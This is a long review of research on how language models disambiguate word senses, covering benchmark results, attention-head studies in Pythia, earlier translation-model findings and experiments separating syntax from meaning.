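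Some of the answers scored as errors may be correct. Zhou and colleagues also built a test with finer distinctions, such as "room for improvement" against "room to pass". Human annotators reviewed 140 of the models' answers that this test marked wrong, and judged 76 of them to be right. A WiC score therefore partly measures whether the model's distinctions between related senses match the dataset's.

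SemCor is a collection of running text with WordNet senses attached to 226,036 words. An item is one labelled word in its sentence, for example "bank" with one of its ten noun senses. Developers have traditionally trained disambiguation programs on SemCor and tested them on other texts, so published scores are usually for those other texts. SemCor's labels contain mistakes. Philippov and colleagues had frontier language models relabel it and retrained three older programs on the new labels, changing nothing else. The programs then scored several points higher on separate tests.

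### How well recent models do

Large models have only recently matched specialised programs. Philippov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yae and others in which GPT-4 scored 70.4% on multiple-choice questions. They also report results from *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o among other models. By their account, GPT-4o scored 83.2 on a standard test, about the same as the specialised program ConSeC, which scored 83.0. On a sample of 400 items, however, GPT-4o scored 82.5 and a human expert scored 91.25. *Exploring the Word Sense Disambiguation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models without special training stayed below the best specialised programs, while a medium-sized model with such training beat them all.

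The 2026 scores are much higher. Philippov and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Glite, gave models 4,861 items and listed the possible WordNet senses for each. GPT-5.5 got 95.6% right, Claude Fable 5 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%. These differences are too small to rank the models. Another Claude model answered the 6% of items that Fable 5's safety filter blocked. Choosing from a list is easier than producing a sense unaided, so these figures are upper limits.

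Part of the increase since 2025 comes from better labels. The same GPT-5.5 answers score 85.4% against the original labels, 91.8% against labels corrected in 2022, and 95.6% against Philippov and colleagues' corrected labels. GPT-4o scored 83.2% against the 2022 labels, so the models themselves improved by roughly 9 points. GPT-5.5 helped select the items for human review, which could favour it. But Claude Fable 5, released after that selection, gained 3.3 points from the new labels, almost as much as the 3.8 points GPT-5.5 gained.

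Always choosing the most frequent sense would get only 61.6% of the items right, so it can't explain these scores. Even if all of GPT-5.5's errors fell among the other 38.4%, it would still get 88.5% of those right. The list of senses normally puts the most frequent one first, but five leading models lost only 0.23 points on average when Philippov and colleagues shuffled the list.

*Inspicio* (2026), a paper on historical languages, concludes from earlier studies that even the strongest systems still make mistakes on senses that are rare or hard to infer from context. But many of the remaining errors concern fine distinctions. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, GPT-5.5's score rose to 98.7%. The experts struggled with such distinctions too, with all three agreeing on a sense for only 124 of the 363 items they reviewed.

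Small models score far lower than frontier models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.8% on the same test, less than it would have scored by always choosing the most frequent sense, and the Pythia models that Rivière and Trott studied are much smaller. We can therefore infer little from frontier models' high scores about the models whose components researchers have examined most closely. A small model that scores low may still be able to distinguish a river bank from a financial bank, because the test requires finer distinctions and the ability to follow instructions.

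### When ratings and vectors disagree

Capone, Auriemma and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Disambiguation*, tested the same decoder-only models in two ways. They prompted the models to rate how similar a word's meaning was in pairs of sentences from Haber and Poesio, and they measured the similarity of the models' vectors for the word. The ratings agreed moderately with people's judgements but did not correlate with the vector similarities, though Scott and colleagues describe this correlation as weak rather than absent. Measuring only the vectors would have missed much of what the models could distinguish.

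One possible cause is that all of a model's vectors point in similar directions, as in the example with the fourth coordinate. Capone and colleagues checked for this and found little of it in two of their three models, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. Scott and colleagues propose another cause, based on how the vectors change from layer to layer. Word order may also contribute, because the target word comes before the cue in many of Haber and Poesio's sentences.

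## Which attention heads carry information from the cue to the ambiguous word?

The most detailed evidence comes from a November 2025 study by Rivière and Trott. They looked for heads in the Pythia models that attend from an ambiguous noun to its cue. They then varied the sentences to find out what those heads respond to, and disabled some of the heads to see whether disambiguation got worse.

### Scoring the models against human judgements

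Rivière and Trott took their sentences from *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021), a dataset of 112 ambiguous English words, 84 of them nouns. Each word appears in four short sentences, two per meaning, and usually only the cue changes. For "bat", the sentences are "He saw a fruit bat" and the same sentence with "furry", "wooden" or "baseball" in place of "fruit". The four sentences make six pairs. Each of 77 students saw one pair per word and rated how related the two uses were, on a five-point scale from "totally unrelated" to "same meaning", which gave about 13 ratings per pair. Scored from 0 to 4, pairs with the same sense averaged 3.46 and pairs with different senses averaged 1.31.

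Rivière and Trott used the 504 noun pairs, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". In 318 of these, the noun is a polyseme, like "lamb", so the results mostly concern related senses rather than unrelated ones like the two main senses of "bank".

For every pair and every layer, they computed the cosine distance between the two states at the noun, and fitted a straight line that predicts the human rating from the distance. A model's score is the share of the variance in the ratings that this line explains:

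$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_p (r_p - \hat{r}_p)^2}{\sum_p (r_p - \bar{r})^2}.$$

Here $r_p$ is the average rating of pair $p$, $\hat{r}_p$ is the line's prediction and $\bar{r}$ is the average over all pairs. The score is 0 if the distances do not help predict the ratings and 1 if they predict every rating exactly.

In its best layer, the model with 14 million parameters (14M) had an $R^2$ of 0.15, compared with 0.524 for the 410-million-parameter model (410M) and 0.598 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the highest in the family. Agreement among the human raters corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.64. With a single predictor, $R^2$ is the square of the correlation, so the correlation between distances and ratings had a magnitude of about 0.39 for 14M and 0.72 for 410M.

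A score well below 1 can still be good, since these scores don't measure accuracy. Trott and Bergen found that two labels explained 66% of the variance in the full set of ratings, verbs included: whether the two uses had the same sense, and whether the word was a homonym or a polyseme. A model that sorted every pair correctly by these labels but represented no finer distinctions would therefore score about 0.66. The smallest model's score of 0.15 may reflect poor disambiguation, or the model's states may contain information about the sense that cosine distance misses.

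### When the ability appears during training

Pythia's developers saved copies, or checkpoints, of each model at many points in training, so Rivière and Trott could follow the score from the first step to the last. They used 154 checkpoints for 14M and 20 for the larger models. The score jumped at steps 1,000 and 2,000 out of 143,000, after about 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. By step 2,000, 14M had nearly reached its final score, but larger models kept improving for much longer.

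To find the heads responsible, Rivière and Trott measured each head's attention weight from the noun to its cue at every checkpoint. The 14M model has 24 heads, four in each of six layers. Its score was highest in layer 3, where two heads, labeled (3,1) and (3,2) by layer and head, began attending to the cue at about the time the score rose. By the end of training, (3,2) gave the cue an average weight of 0.76, far more than the typical head. Across both models, changes in the attention of certain heads accounted for up to 77% of the variation in the score over training.

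This correlation is weak evidence that the heads cause the improvement. A model learns a great deal between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so any two measures that rise during that period will correlate. For example, Rivière and Trott compared the probabilities that 14M assigned to phrases in the normal order, such as "wooden beam", and in the reverse order, "beam wooden". The preference for the normal order also developed in jumps, at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, and it predicted the disambiguation score much better than the number of training steps did. So the two heads may have learned to connect a noun with the word that modifies it, which helps with both grammar and meaning.

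The timing was similar in nine other training runs of 14M, which used the same data but different random starting weights, but the location of the heads varied. The head with the strongest attention to the cue was in layer 3 in roughly half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others. "Head (3,2)" therefore refers to a head in one particular trained model, and a different head may do the same work in another model of identical design.

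### What the heads respond to

In "marinated lamb", the cue comes directly before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous word would look like a disambiguation head in these sentences. Rivière and Trott ran three tests to tell the two kinds of head apart.

They first measured how strongly each head attends to the preceding word in general and subtracted this from its attention to the cue. They then separated the cue from the noun with a phrase that has little meaning of its own, as in "tense kind of atmosphere" and "friendly sort of lamb". In the last test, they changed the word class of the cue. A verb indicates the sense of the noun in "He polished the case" and "He filed the case", and a noun indicates the sense of the verb in "The glass was broken" and "The promise was broken".

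| Test | 14M (24 heads) | 410M (384 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| More attention to the cue than to preceding words in general | (3,1) and (3,2), but only (3,2) at the end of training | 11 heads, including (1,14), (6,5) and (23,8) |
| Attention to the cue across an inserted phrase | (3,1) only | several heads, including (1,7), (1,14) and (24,8) |
| Attention to cues of other word classes | different heads for nouns and verbs, mostly in layer 6 | some heads for both, including (1,7), (1,14), (4,7) and (6,10) |

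Head (3,2) of the small model is largely a previous-word head with some extra preference for modifiers, since in "friendly sort of lamb" it attended mostly to "of". Head (3,1) attended to the cue despite the words in between, but neither head responded much to cues of other word classes. Rivière and Trott conclude that these heads help disambiguate nouns but are not general disambiguation heads.

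In 410M, by contrast, some heads attended to the cue regardless of its position or word class, although a few had preferences, such as (6,5) for nouns and (4,4) for verbs. Rivière and Trott speculate that a larger model has room for heads with more abstract functions.

However, in all of these sentences the cue is one of very few words with much content. A head could therefore pass every test just by skipping words like "the", "was" and "of" and attending to the last informative word, even if it responded in the same way to unambiguous words. Such a head would be more general than a previous-word head, but its function wouldn't be disambiguation. A head with any given pattern is also easier to find among 384 heads than among 24.

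### What happens without these heads

Attention weights can't show whether the rest of the model uses what a head copies, so Rivière and Trott also set the query and key weights of the chosen heads to zero and measured the score again. For comparison, they did the same to other heads in the same layers.

Setting a head's queries and keys to zero is milder than removing the head. It makes all the scores in the attention formula equal, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the available words. In "She liked the marinated lamb", each of the five words would get a weight of 0.2. A head like (3,2) would then copy about a quarter as much from "marinated" as before, and more from "she", "liked" and "the". In a second version, Rivière and Trott replaced the query and key weights with the almost untrained ones from step 1 of training.

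In 14M, disabling the target heads clearly lowered the layer 3 score more than disabling the comparison heads did. Zeroing the heads' weights produced an extra drop that averaged 0.03 over training, or 21% of the intact model's score. Resetting the weights to their step 1 values produced an extra drop of 0.05, or 33%.

Disabling head (3,1) did more harm early in training, whereas disabling head (3,2) did more harm later. Disabling both lowered the score more consistently throughout. Rivière and Trott provisionally call this "passing the baton", since one head seems to take over work that another did first, but the mechanism is unknown. Studying only a finished model may therefore miss heads that were important during training but have little effect by the end.

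The six heads tested in the 410M model ranked highest on an index combining five measures: attention to noun cues, attention to verb cues, attention to cues across an inserted phrase, how much attention to cues exceeded attention to preceding words, and how closely attention tracked the score during training. Disabling these heads lowered the average score across layers by only 0.001 more than disabling the comparison heads. There was no detectable difference in layer 24, the last layer and the one with the best score.

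The heads with more general attention patterns had a much smaller effect than the others. One might have expected them to have a larger effect if 410M had developed a dedicated disambiguation circuit and these heads were its main parts.

### Redundant heads or the wrong heads?

Rivière and Trott think redundancy is a likely reason for the small effect. If several heads copy information from "marinated" to "lamb", the others can still do so when one is disabled. The way the loss varied across layers gives this some support. All six heads are in the first six layers. The loss was most visible in the first twelve layers but had disappeared by the last ones, so later layers apparently made up for what the early heads no longer supplied. Backup components may have taken over, or later heads may copy from the cue whether or not the early heads work.

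But Rivière and Trott may also have disabled the wrong heads. They chose the six because these heads attend to cues in many kinds of sentence, but the ablation test used only the original sentences, where the cue comes directly before the noun. A previous-word head is enough to find the cue in those sentences, and the index scores such heads low. Rivière and Trott acknowledge that the most robust heads need not be the most important for these sentences. The six also leave out (1,7), which attended to the cue across the inserted phrase and in other word classes, and (24,8), which is in the layer where the score is highest.

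One could distinguish these explanations by disabling each of the 384 heads in turn, then in groups. If disabling a head outside the six caused a large loss, the selection would be at fault. If no single head mattered much but a group did, redundancy would be the better explanation. Rivière and Trott discuss their 410M results as the effects of individual heads, so the question remains open. Redundancy is probably at least part of the answer, because the early loss was measurable and then vanished. But even if all of that loss fell in the first twelve layers, it would average only about 0.002 there, and poor selection could explain such a small loss equally well.

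The clearer result for 14M has a different weakness. Kadem and Zheng point out that one head can serve several functions depending on context, so an ablation may show that a head is important without showing what it does. If (3,1) and (3,2) also link nouns to their modifiers for grammatical reasons, disabling them would damage that function too, and the score wouldn't reveal it. To separate such functions, researchers need a finer tool, such as a sparse autoencoder trained on attention head outputs.

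### Where a head attends and what it copies

Rivière and Trott changed only the query and key weights, so they tested only how much it matters where a head attends. They suggest that later work study the value weights, which affect what the head copies from there.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines another task, in which a model puts a word back together after the input splits it into unusual pieces. Patching the value vectors in an early layer reproduced nearly all of the attention effect, while patching queries, keys or attention patterns did almost nothing. Three heads were mainly responsible. One closed 17% of the gap that the experiment measured and the other two together closed 7%, but all three together closed 39%. This is 15 percentage points more than the sum of the separate effects, so the heads interact in the sense used here.

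The result on rebuilding words from their pieces makes it risky to conclude from the small effect in 410M that attention heads contribute little. Rebuilding a word is a different task from choosing its sense, though, and Rivière and Trott did find an effect of queries and keys in 14M. One could test the heads' contribution by replacing the value vector at "marinated" with the one at "friendly", in one head at a time and then in several, with the attention weights held fixed.

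### What translation models showed earlier

Machine translation researchers had studied attention and word senses several years earlier, using words such as the German noun *Schlange*, which can mean a snake or a line of people. The models of that time had an encoder that processed the whole German sentence, with attention in both directions, and a decoder that then generated the English sentence while attending to the encoder's states.

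In *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018) found that their transformer's decoder attended more to the source word when translating ambiguous nouns than when translating nouns or words in general. They had expected it to attend more to the surrounding words, which contain the cues. The average attention weight on the source word was 0.74 for ambiguous nouns, 0.69 for all nouns and 0.57 for all words. These figures use the highest weight among the heads in each layer, so they don't describe a typical head. Translations were also more often correct when the weight on the ambiguous noun was high.

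Tang and colleagues inferred that the encoder had already put the relevant context into the noun's state, where the decoder could get it. They tested this a year later in *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, 2019) by training a classifier to judge whether a proposed translation matched the sense of an ambiguous German noun. For German to English, the classifier was right 63.2% of the time when given the noun's fixed embedding and 97.2% when given its state from the encoder's last layer. States from the first layer already gave a large part of the improvement, and accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer.

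Tang and colleagues also looked at attention inside the encoder, averaged over heads. In the first layer, 87% of the ambiguous nouns attended most strongly to themselves. From the second layer on, attention shifted to other words, and ambiguous nouns attended more to their context than nouns in general did. The encoder may therefore have treated ambiguous words differently, a possibility Rivière and Trott didn't test in Pythia. The evidence is only suggestive because Tang and colleagues didn't intervene on any head, and the ambiguous nouns may have differed from the others in frequency or in the sentences around them.

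The decoder result is a reason for caution in studying today's models, because a head can get information about a cue without attending to it, as in the earlier example of "pond" and "trees". A search based on attention to the cue would overlook such a head.

The closest recent study of individual heads also concerns translation, but with decoder-only language models. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) examined four open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Instead of word senses, they studied phrases whose translation depends on context, such as "it", which becomes *er*, *sie* or *es* in German according to the gender of the noun it refers to. The structure is similar, though, because a cue elsewhere in the text determines how the model should treat an ambiguous word.

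Maka and colleagues' method can set a head's attention to the cue to any chosen level. Lowering it to 0.01 tests whether the model relies on that attention, and raising it to 0.99 tests whether more would help. Trying 0.99 on every head and every pair of positions would take thousands of runs, so they first used gradients to estimate how a small change in each attention weight would affect the result. They then ran the full test on the most promising few per cent.

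A head's attention to the cue was a poor guide to whether the head mattered. In the smaller EuroLLM model, one head attended strongly to the cue in sentences that test auxiliary verbs, but setting this attention anywhere between 0.01 and 0.99 made no significant difference. Maka and colleagues suspect that other heads serve the same function. When they forced another head in that model to attend to the cue, accuracy on German pronouns rose by 3 percentage points, from 83.14%. This head also improved results for other kinds of ambiguity and other languages, so it seems generally useful rather than specific to pronouns.

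These findings make the redundancy explanation for 410M more plausible, though they come from different models and a different task. They also suggest forcing a head such as (1,14) to attend more to "marinated", which Rivière and Trott didn't try. If this raised the score, it would show that the head can carry useful information about the sense, even if the model normally gets that information by another route.

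### Do these heads treat ambiguous words differently?

A disambiguation head should do something for "marinated lamb" that it doesn't do for "marinated pork", where the noun has no animal sense to exclude. Rivière and Trott leave this comparison to future work. Without it, we can't rule out that the heads they identified add context to any noun.

Some evidence suggests that models add context to all words, but much more to some than to others. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, placed 800 words in the same 128 sentence templates and measured how much each word's state changed across them. They also measured how informative each word was by itself, based on how far it shifted the model's answers to 150 questions. In Llama 3.2-1B, the model they report in most detail, the less informative words, which tended to be frequent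 or unspecific, changed more with their context.

Ambiguous words tend to be frequent, so a model might add more context to "lamb" than to a rarer noun because "lamb" is common rather than because it is ambiguous. A fair comparison between "lamb" and "pork" would require the two nouns to have similar frequencies.

Cho and colleagues also object to naming heads after the attention patterns that researchers happen to notice. They describe a head by its weights instead. One can write the score that a head at $x_i$ gives to an earlier word $x_j$, leaving out the constant, as

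$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(x_j \cdot v_k),$$

where each $u_k$ and $v_k$ is a direction in the space of states and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of that pairing. A term is large only when the current word matches $u_k$ and the earlier word matches $v_k$. One pairing might match nouns with adjectives and another might match animals with words about cooking, both in the same head. Whether a head is "for" disambiguation then becomes a question about which pairings are strong, and the answer can be a matter of degree. Cho and colleagues haven't applied this to ambiguous words.

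Artificial words allow a more controlled comparison. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on recipes and children's stories in which they had merged pairs of words. For example, they replaced both "structure" and "marmelade" with "structalade", an artificial homonym, and both "mango" and "papaya" with "papango", which works more like a general term for the two fruits. The models' internal states separated the two meanings of words like "structalade" but left the meaning of words like "papango" unspecific.

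The models therefore didn't separate every pair of meanings that shared a word, even though the training texts had used different words for them before the merger. Heads that add context to every word would produce this result without a special mechanism for homonyms. Mangoes and papayas occur in similar contexts, so these heads would create similar states for the two uses of "papango" and very different states for the two uses of "structalade". Regneri and colleagues also found that the activity of the MLP layers became more varied as they added ambiguous words to the training text.

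## Do syntax and word meaning contribute through separate parts of the network?

Grammar can distinguish the noun "bank" from the verb, but "the river bank" and "the savings bank" have the same grammar, so only the meaning of "river" or "savings" can show which sense is intended. Many sentences contain both kinds of evidence. In "she banks her wages", the position after "she" marks "banks" as a verb, and "wages" suggests depositing money rather than tilting an aircraft. A model could process the two kinds of evidence with different heads and neurons, or with the same ones.

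Many English words can be both nouns and verbs. In *Word class flexibility*, Li, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found that about 25% of words used mostly as nouns also occur as verbs, and 47% of words used mostly as verbs also occur as nouns, counting a word only if the rarer class made up at least 5% of its uses. They also asked people to rate how similar the noun and verb meanings of 138 frequent words were, from 0 to 2. "Work" scored 2 and "ring" scored 0. The noun and verb "work" therefore differ in word class but hardly in meaning, while the noun and verb "ring" differ in both, and the two noun senses of "bank" differ only in meaning.

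An experiment that uses only words like "ring" can't show whether a component responds to the change in part of speech or the change in meaning. Some of Scott and colleagues' test words have this problem, such as "scroll", which is a noun for an ancient text in one sentence and a verb for an action on a screen in another.

Neuroscientists use double dissociation as a standard test of whether two functions depend on separate parts of the brain. Damage to one region impairs the first function but spares the second, and damage to another region does the reverse. For "bank", removing one set of a model's components would make it confuse the noun with the verb but still distinguish rivers from money, and removing another set would have the opposite effect. Both results are necessary because either one alone could occur if one task were just easier to disrupt than the other.

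No published study seems to have run this test on word senses or examined causally how a language model tells nouns from verbs. The closest evidence comes from studies of behaviour, other kinds of ambiguity and the geometry of whole-sentence vectors.

### Nouns and verbs from the outside

*The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) tested GPT-2 and an older type of network on prompts containing a word that could be a noun or a verb. The models completed the sentences, and a parser labelled the word's class in each. Without a cue to the word's class, the average probability of the verb reading was about 0.4, but it varied greatly across prompts. When the cue came after the ambiguous word, the probability was close to 0 or 1, as it should be. Other cues were less reliable, and for some prompts that called for a verb, the probability of the verb reading stayed below 0.5.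 GPT-2 can therefore use grammatical cues to word class, but the experiment doesn't show which components do so.

Grammar and meaning may also be hard to separate because grammar is evidence about meaning. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) trained models on altered text and found that shuffling word order harmed verb learning more than replacing words did, while the opposite was true for nouns. If models learn what verbs mean largely from sentence structure, there is less reason to expect them to process structure and verb meaning separately.

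### Sentences with two possible structures

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) traced how two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, handle a grammatical ambiguity. They used garden path sentences, which at first suggest one structure and then turn out to have another. In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill is what the politician signed if a comma comes next, but it is the subject of a new clause if "was" comes next. In a second type of sentence, "The guitarist knew the song" can end there or continue with "was too long".

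They had 24 sentences of each type and made unambiguous versions by changing the verb. "Rejected" needs an object, so it permits only the first reading of the politician sentence, and "arrived" can't take one, so it permits only the second. Pythia's predictions shifted in the right direction. With the ambiguous verbs, it favoured the comma in the politician sentences but "was" in the guitarist sentences. (A third type of sentence dropped out because the chosen continuations were both improbable.)

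The next step was to find the features behind these preferences. Hanna and Mueller extracted features with sparse autoencoders and estimated how much the difference between the two predictions would change if they set each feature to zero. With $a$ for the feature's activation and $m$ for the difference in probability, the basic estimate is

$$\text{effect} \approx a \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

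They averaged the slope over several points between zero and $a$ because the slope at a single point is often misleading. They then kept only the features with a large enough effect, which left circuits of 155 features for the guitarist sentences and 65 for the politician sentences in Pythia. They labelled all of these features by hand.

Most of the features were word detectors in the earliest layers. One affected the prediction even though it responded to "the", which gives no evidence about which structure is right. Hanna and Mueller classify such features as shallow heuristics. Features in later layers were more like grammatical categories, and responded to subjects, objects or the ends of subordinate clauses. Some features had no clear interpretation.

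Hanna and Mueller tested whether Pythia uses the grammatical features by changing them directly. At the last noun of the politician sentences, they turned the subject features up and the object features off, and moved the end of the clause in the same way. Pythia then favoured "was" over the comma. The opposite change reversed its preference in the guitarist sentences, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. The interventions also worked on nearly 16,000 further sentences, which is strong evidence that these features affect how Pythia continues a sentence.

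The result for Gemma is a little weaker. In the guitarist sentences, the intervention raised the probability of a full stop from 0.000005 to only 0.004. This made a full stop more likely than "was", but other words had probably become more likely than either, so the intervention may have disrupted the prediction rather than switched the structure.

Features for both readings were active in the ambiguous sentences. In Pythia, more than half of the features for each reading were active on average, so the model had not discarded the less likely structure. Hanna and Mueller also trained a classifier to recover sentence structure from the model's states. It gave both readings some probability, but this adds little evidence because it usually did the same when the verb permitted only one reading.

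Finally, they asked the models questions about complete sentences, such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled". The right answer is no, because someone else fed the chicken to the boy. Pythia tended to give the same answer to every question and scored 50%. Gemma scored 83.3% on one type of sentence and 70.9% on the other, but apparently relied on different features from those it had used to predict the next word. The two sets of features overlapped by 0% for one type and 0.2% for the other. The features that most affected the answers generally promoted "yes" or "no", and changing the subject and object features made little difference.

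Some researchers study word senses by asking a model what "bank" means, while others measure its next-word predictions. If the two tasks use different features, a circuit that explains one may not explain the other.

### How complete are the circuits?

Researchers test a circuit by removing everything outside it and checking how much of the model's behaviour remains. Hanna and Mueller used a score called faithfulness,

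$$F = \text{average of } \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is now the difference between the logits of the two continuations. $C$ is the circuit alone, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all features removed. A complete circuit would score 1.

The 155-feature circuit scored 0.20, so it recovered about a fifth of the effect. The 65-feature circuit scored 3.48, which is no better, because a circuit that matched the full effect would score 1. For example, with invented numbers, suppose that all the features together push "was" up by 5 and the comma up by 4, for a net effect of 1. A circuit that kept 4.5 of the push for "was" and 1 of the push for the comma would have a net effect of 3.5. Hanna and Mueller think something like this happened, and that they missed many features that favour the comma. The score is also an average of ratios,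 so a few sentences with a denominator near zero could inflate it.

Gemma's circuits, with 179 and 182 features, scored only 0.07 and 0.23. A score close to 1 would require many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. Even the reported scores depend on keeping all features from the first layer or layers, including those outside the circuit.

These circuits are therefore lists of influential features rather than complete mechanisms. They can show that grammatical features matter, but they can't rule out that features for word meaning matter too, because the lists may be missing some of them. Hanna and Mueller also didn't test how the features combine, for example whether a later feature needs two earlier ones together or either one is enough.

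Their results don't transfer directly to word senses either. In "After the politician signed the bill", "bill" means a proposed law under both structures, although the word can also mean an invoice or a bird's beak. The intervention on subjects and objects therefore switches the structure without having to change the word's sense.

### Pronouns that depend on meaning or on grammar

Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of evidence more directly in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*. They used sentences such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", where "he" refers to Paul but would refer to George if the last word were "available". In a matched control, the researchers changed "Paul" to "they" and hid the last word, so that only "weren't" or "wasn't" showed whom the pronoun referred to.

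They made 200 such pairs and concentrated on the largest version of ALBERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. It got both versions right in 31.5% of pairs when it had to use meaning and in 88.5% when it could use grammar. They analysed the pairs it got right in both conditions, about 58, judging from their statistical tests.

Yamakoshi and colleagues patched activations from one version of a sentence into the other, first for whole layers and then for single heads. When the pronoun's referent depended on meaning, 23 of ALBERT's 64 heads had a significant effect in at least one layer and position. Information from "successful" first went to other tokens in the sentence, including the comma, and from there to the two names. In the last layer, a head at the pronoun attended to one of the names. When the pronoun's referent depended on grammar, information went more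 directly from the verb to the pronoun.

However, these separate routes shared some heads. Head 8, for example, moved information from the verb to the pronoun in the grammatical condition, and from "successful" to places such as the comma in the other condition. ALBERT uses the same head weights in every layer, which may make a head more likely to have several uses. Yamakoshi and colleagues describe their findings about the differences between heads as highly exploratory. They also point out that patching one head at a time misses heads that can replace each other, and measures separate contributions for heads that work only together.

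The longer route may not be specific to meaning. "Successful" identifies Paul only in combination with "tried to call", whereas "weren't" is next to the pronoun and only has to be matched with a plural. In "the river bank", the cue is also next to the target word and needs little other context, so this meaning cue could take a route more like the grammatical one. A pronoun also refers to something named elsewhere in the text, so a head can find the answer by attending to the right name. No word in the sentence is the answer for "bank", so the head that attends to one of the two names would have no equivalent role. The earlier steps, which spread information from a cue to other words, might still be similar.

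### Shared components, partly separate directions

Newer studies suggest that the answer depends on what counts as a part. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for tasks that depend on the rules of language (formal) with circuits for tasks that depend on using language in the world (functional). Every circuit included every MLP layer, and the parts they shared spanned the whole depth of the models. Without these shared parts, each circuit shrank to half its size or less. However, the split between formal and functional tasks differs from the one between grammar and word meaning, and a whole MLP layer is a coarse unit, since two tasks could use different neurons in the same layer.

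Attention heads can be more specialised. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) reviews many studies that found heads for particular grammatical relations, such as subject or object. Some of the Pythia heads that attend to disambiguating cues also attended more to cues of one word class. But a syntactic head could still help determine a word's sense. For example, a head that finds a noun's modifier could carry meaning from "river" to "bank".

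Syntax and meaning could also use the same neurons but different directions in the space of states. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested this by learning to split sentence vectors into a syntactic part, a semantic part and a remainder. They trained the split on paraphrases, which have the same meaning in different words, and on sentences with the same grammatical template but different content. They tried three versions of the split. The strictest only allowed sorting neurons into groups. The second allowed rotating the space first, and the third allowed first applying any reversible linear transformation that was not too extreme.

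They then checked whether each part of the vector placed a new sentence near the right kind of match. If the syntactic part finds grammatical matches with accuracy $s$ and the semantic part finds them with accuracy $t$, the selectivity for syntax is $(s - t)/s$. It is 0 if both parts do equally well and 1 if the semantic part never finds them. The selectivity for meaning is calculated the same way, using matches in meaning and swapping the roles of the two parts.

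| How Saha and colleagues split the vectors | Selectivity for syntax | Selectivity for meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting neurons into groups | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotating the space first | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Reversible linear transformation | 0.94 | 0.66 |

(These values are for the single nearest match. The paper attributes them to Pythia 410M in one place and to GPT-2 XL in another.)

The neurons overlapped heavily, but the directions were much easier to separate. The separation was incomplete, since the syntactic part found matches in meaning about a third as often as the semantic part did. Paraphrases also tend to share words, which makes matches in meaning easier to find. For language models, Saha and colleagues measured only which sentences ended up near each other, although the abstract describes the result as a dissociation under ablation. They measured how ablating subspaces affected performance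 only in small recurrent networks, and they name behavioural tests on language models as a next step.

Something similar holds in a far larger model. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. To isolate the syntax of a sentence, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of word classes. To isolate its meaning, they averaged the vectors of its translations into six languages. They then removed one or the other from the sentence's vector $x$ by subtracting the part that lies along the average $c$:

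$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot c}{\lVert c \rVert^2}\, c.$$

Before anything was removed, a classifier could identify the sequence of word classes 85% of the time. Removing syntax reduced this to 10%, while removing meaning left it at 85%. In a second test, the correct paraphrase was among the three nearest candidates 85% of the time. Removing meaning lowered this to 66%, and removing syntax raised it to 90%. This is the pattern of a double dissociation, but each figure comes from the best-performing layer, so it could hide damage in other layers.

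Acevedo and colleagues also compared which sentences were neighbours in the original set with which were neighbours among the paraphrases, and this measure separated syntax and meaning less cleanly. Removing meaning hardly affected syntax, but removing syntax reduced the similarity in meaning, possibly because word order and word class help to establish who did what to whom. In all of these tests, the researchers changed stored sentence vectors and did not intervene while the model was producing text, so we don't know whether the model's later layers use the two kinds of information separately.

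Syntax may not be a single part of the network. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) intervened on the predictions of four models with about 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, looking for a single direction in the state that controls a grammatical choice, such as "is" or "are" after "the man near the cabinet". Directions learned in one language also worked in others, and worked consistently better there than on unrelated grammatical constructions. If agreement in number and agreement in gender have different directions, there may be no general syntactic part for a disambiguation circuit to use.

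### How one could test "bank"

The method of Boguraev and colleagues would suit the missing experiment. One could learn one direction that separates "bank" as a noun from "bank" as a verb, and another that separates the river sense from the money sense. Writing $b$ for the current state, $s$ for the state from the other sentence and $u$ for a direction of length one, the intervention

$$b' = b + (s \cdot u - b \cdot u)\, u$$

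replaces only the value along that direction and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. If the parts are separate, swapping word class should change which kinds of words can follow but not whether the text is about money, and swapping the sense should do the reverse. All the cues would have to come before "bank". A direction that an experimenter has trained may also work for the wrong reasons, so one would need a control like the one Boguraev and colleagues used, in which the same contexts go with arbitrary, ungrammatical continuations.

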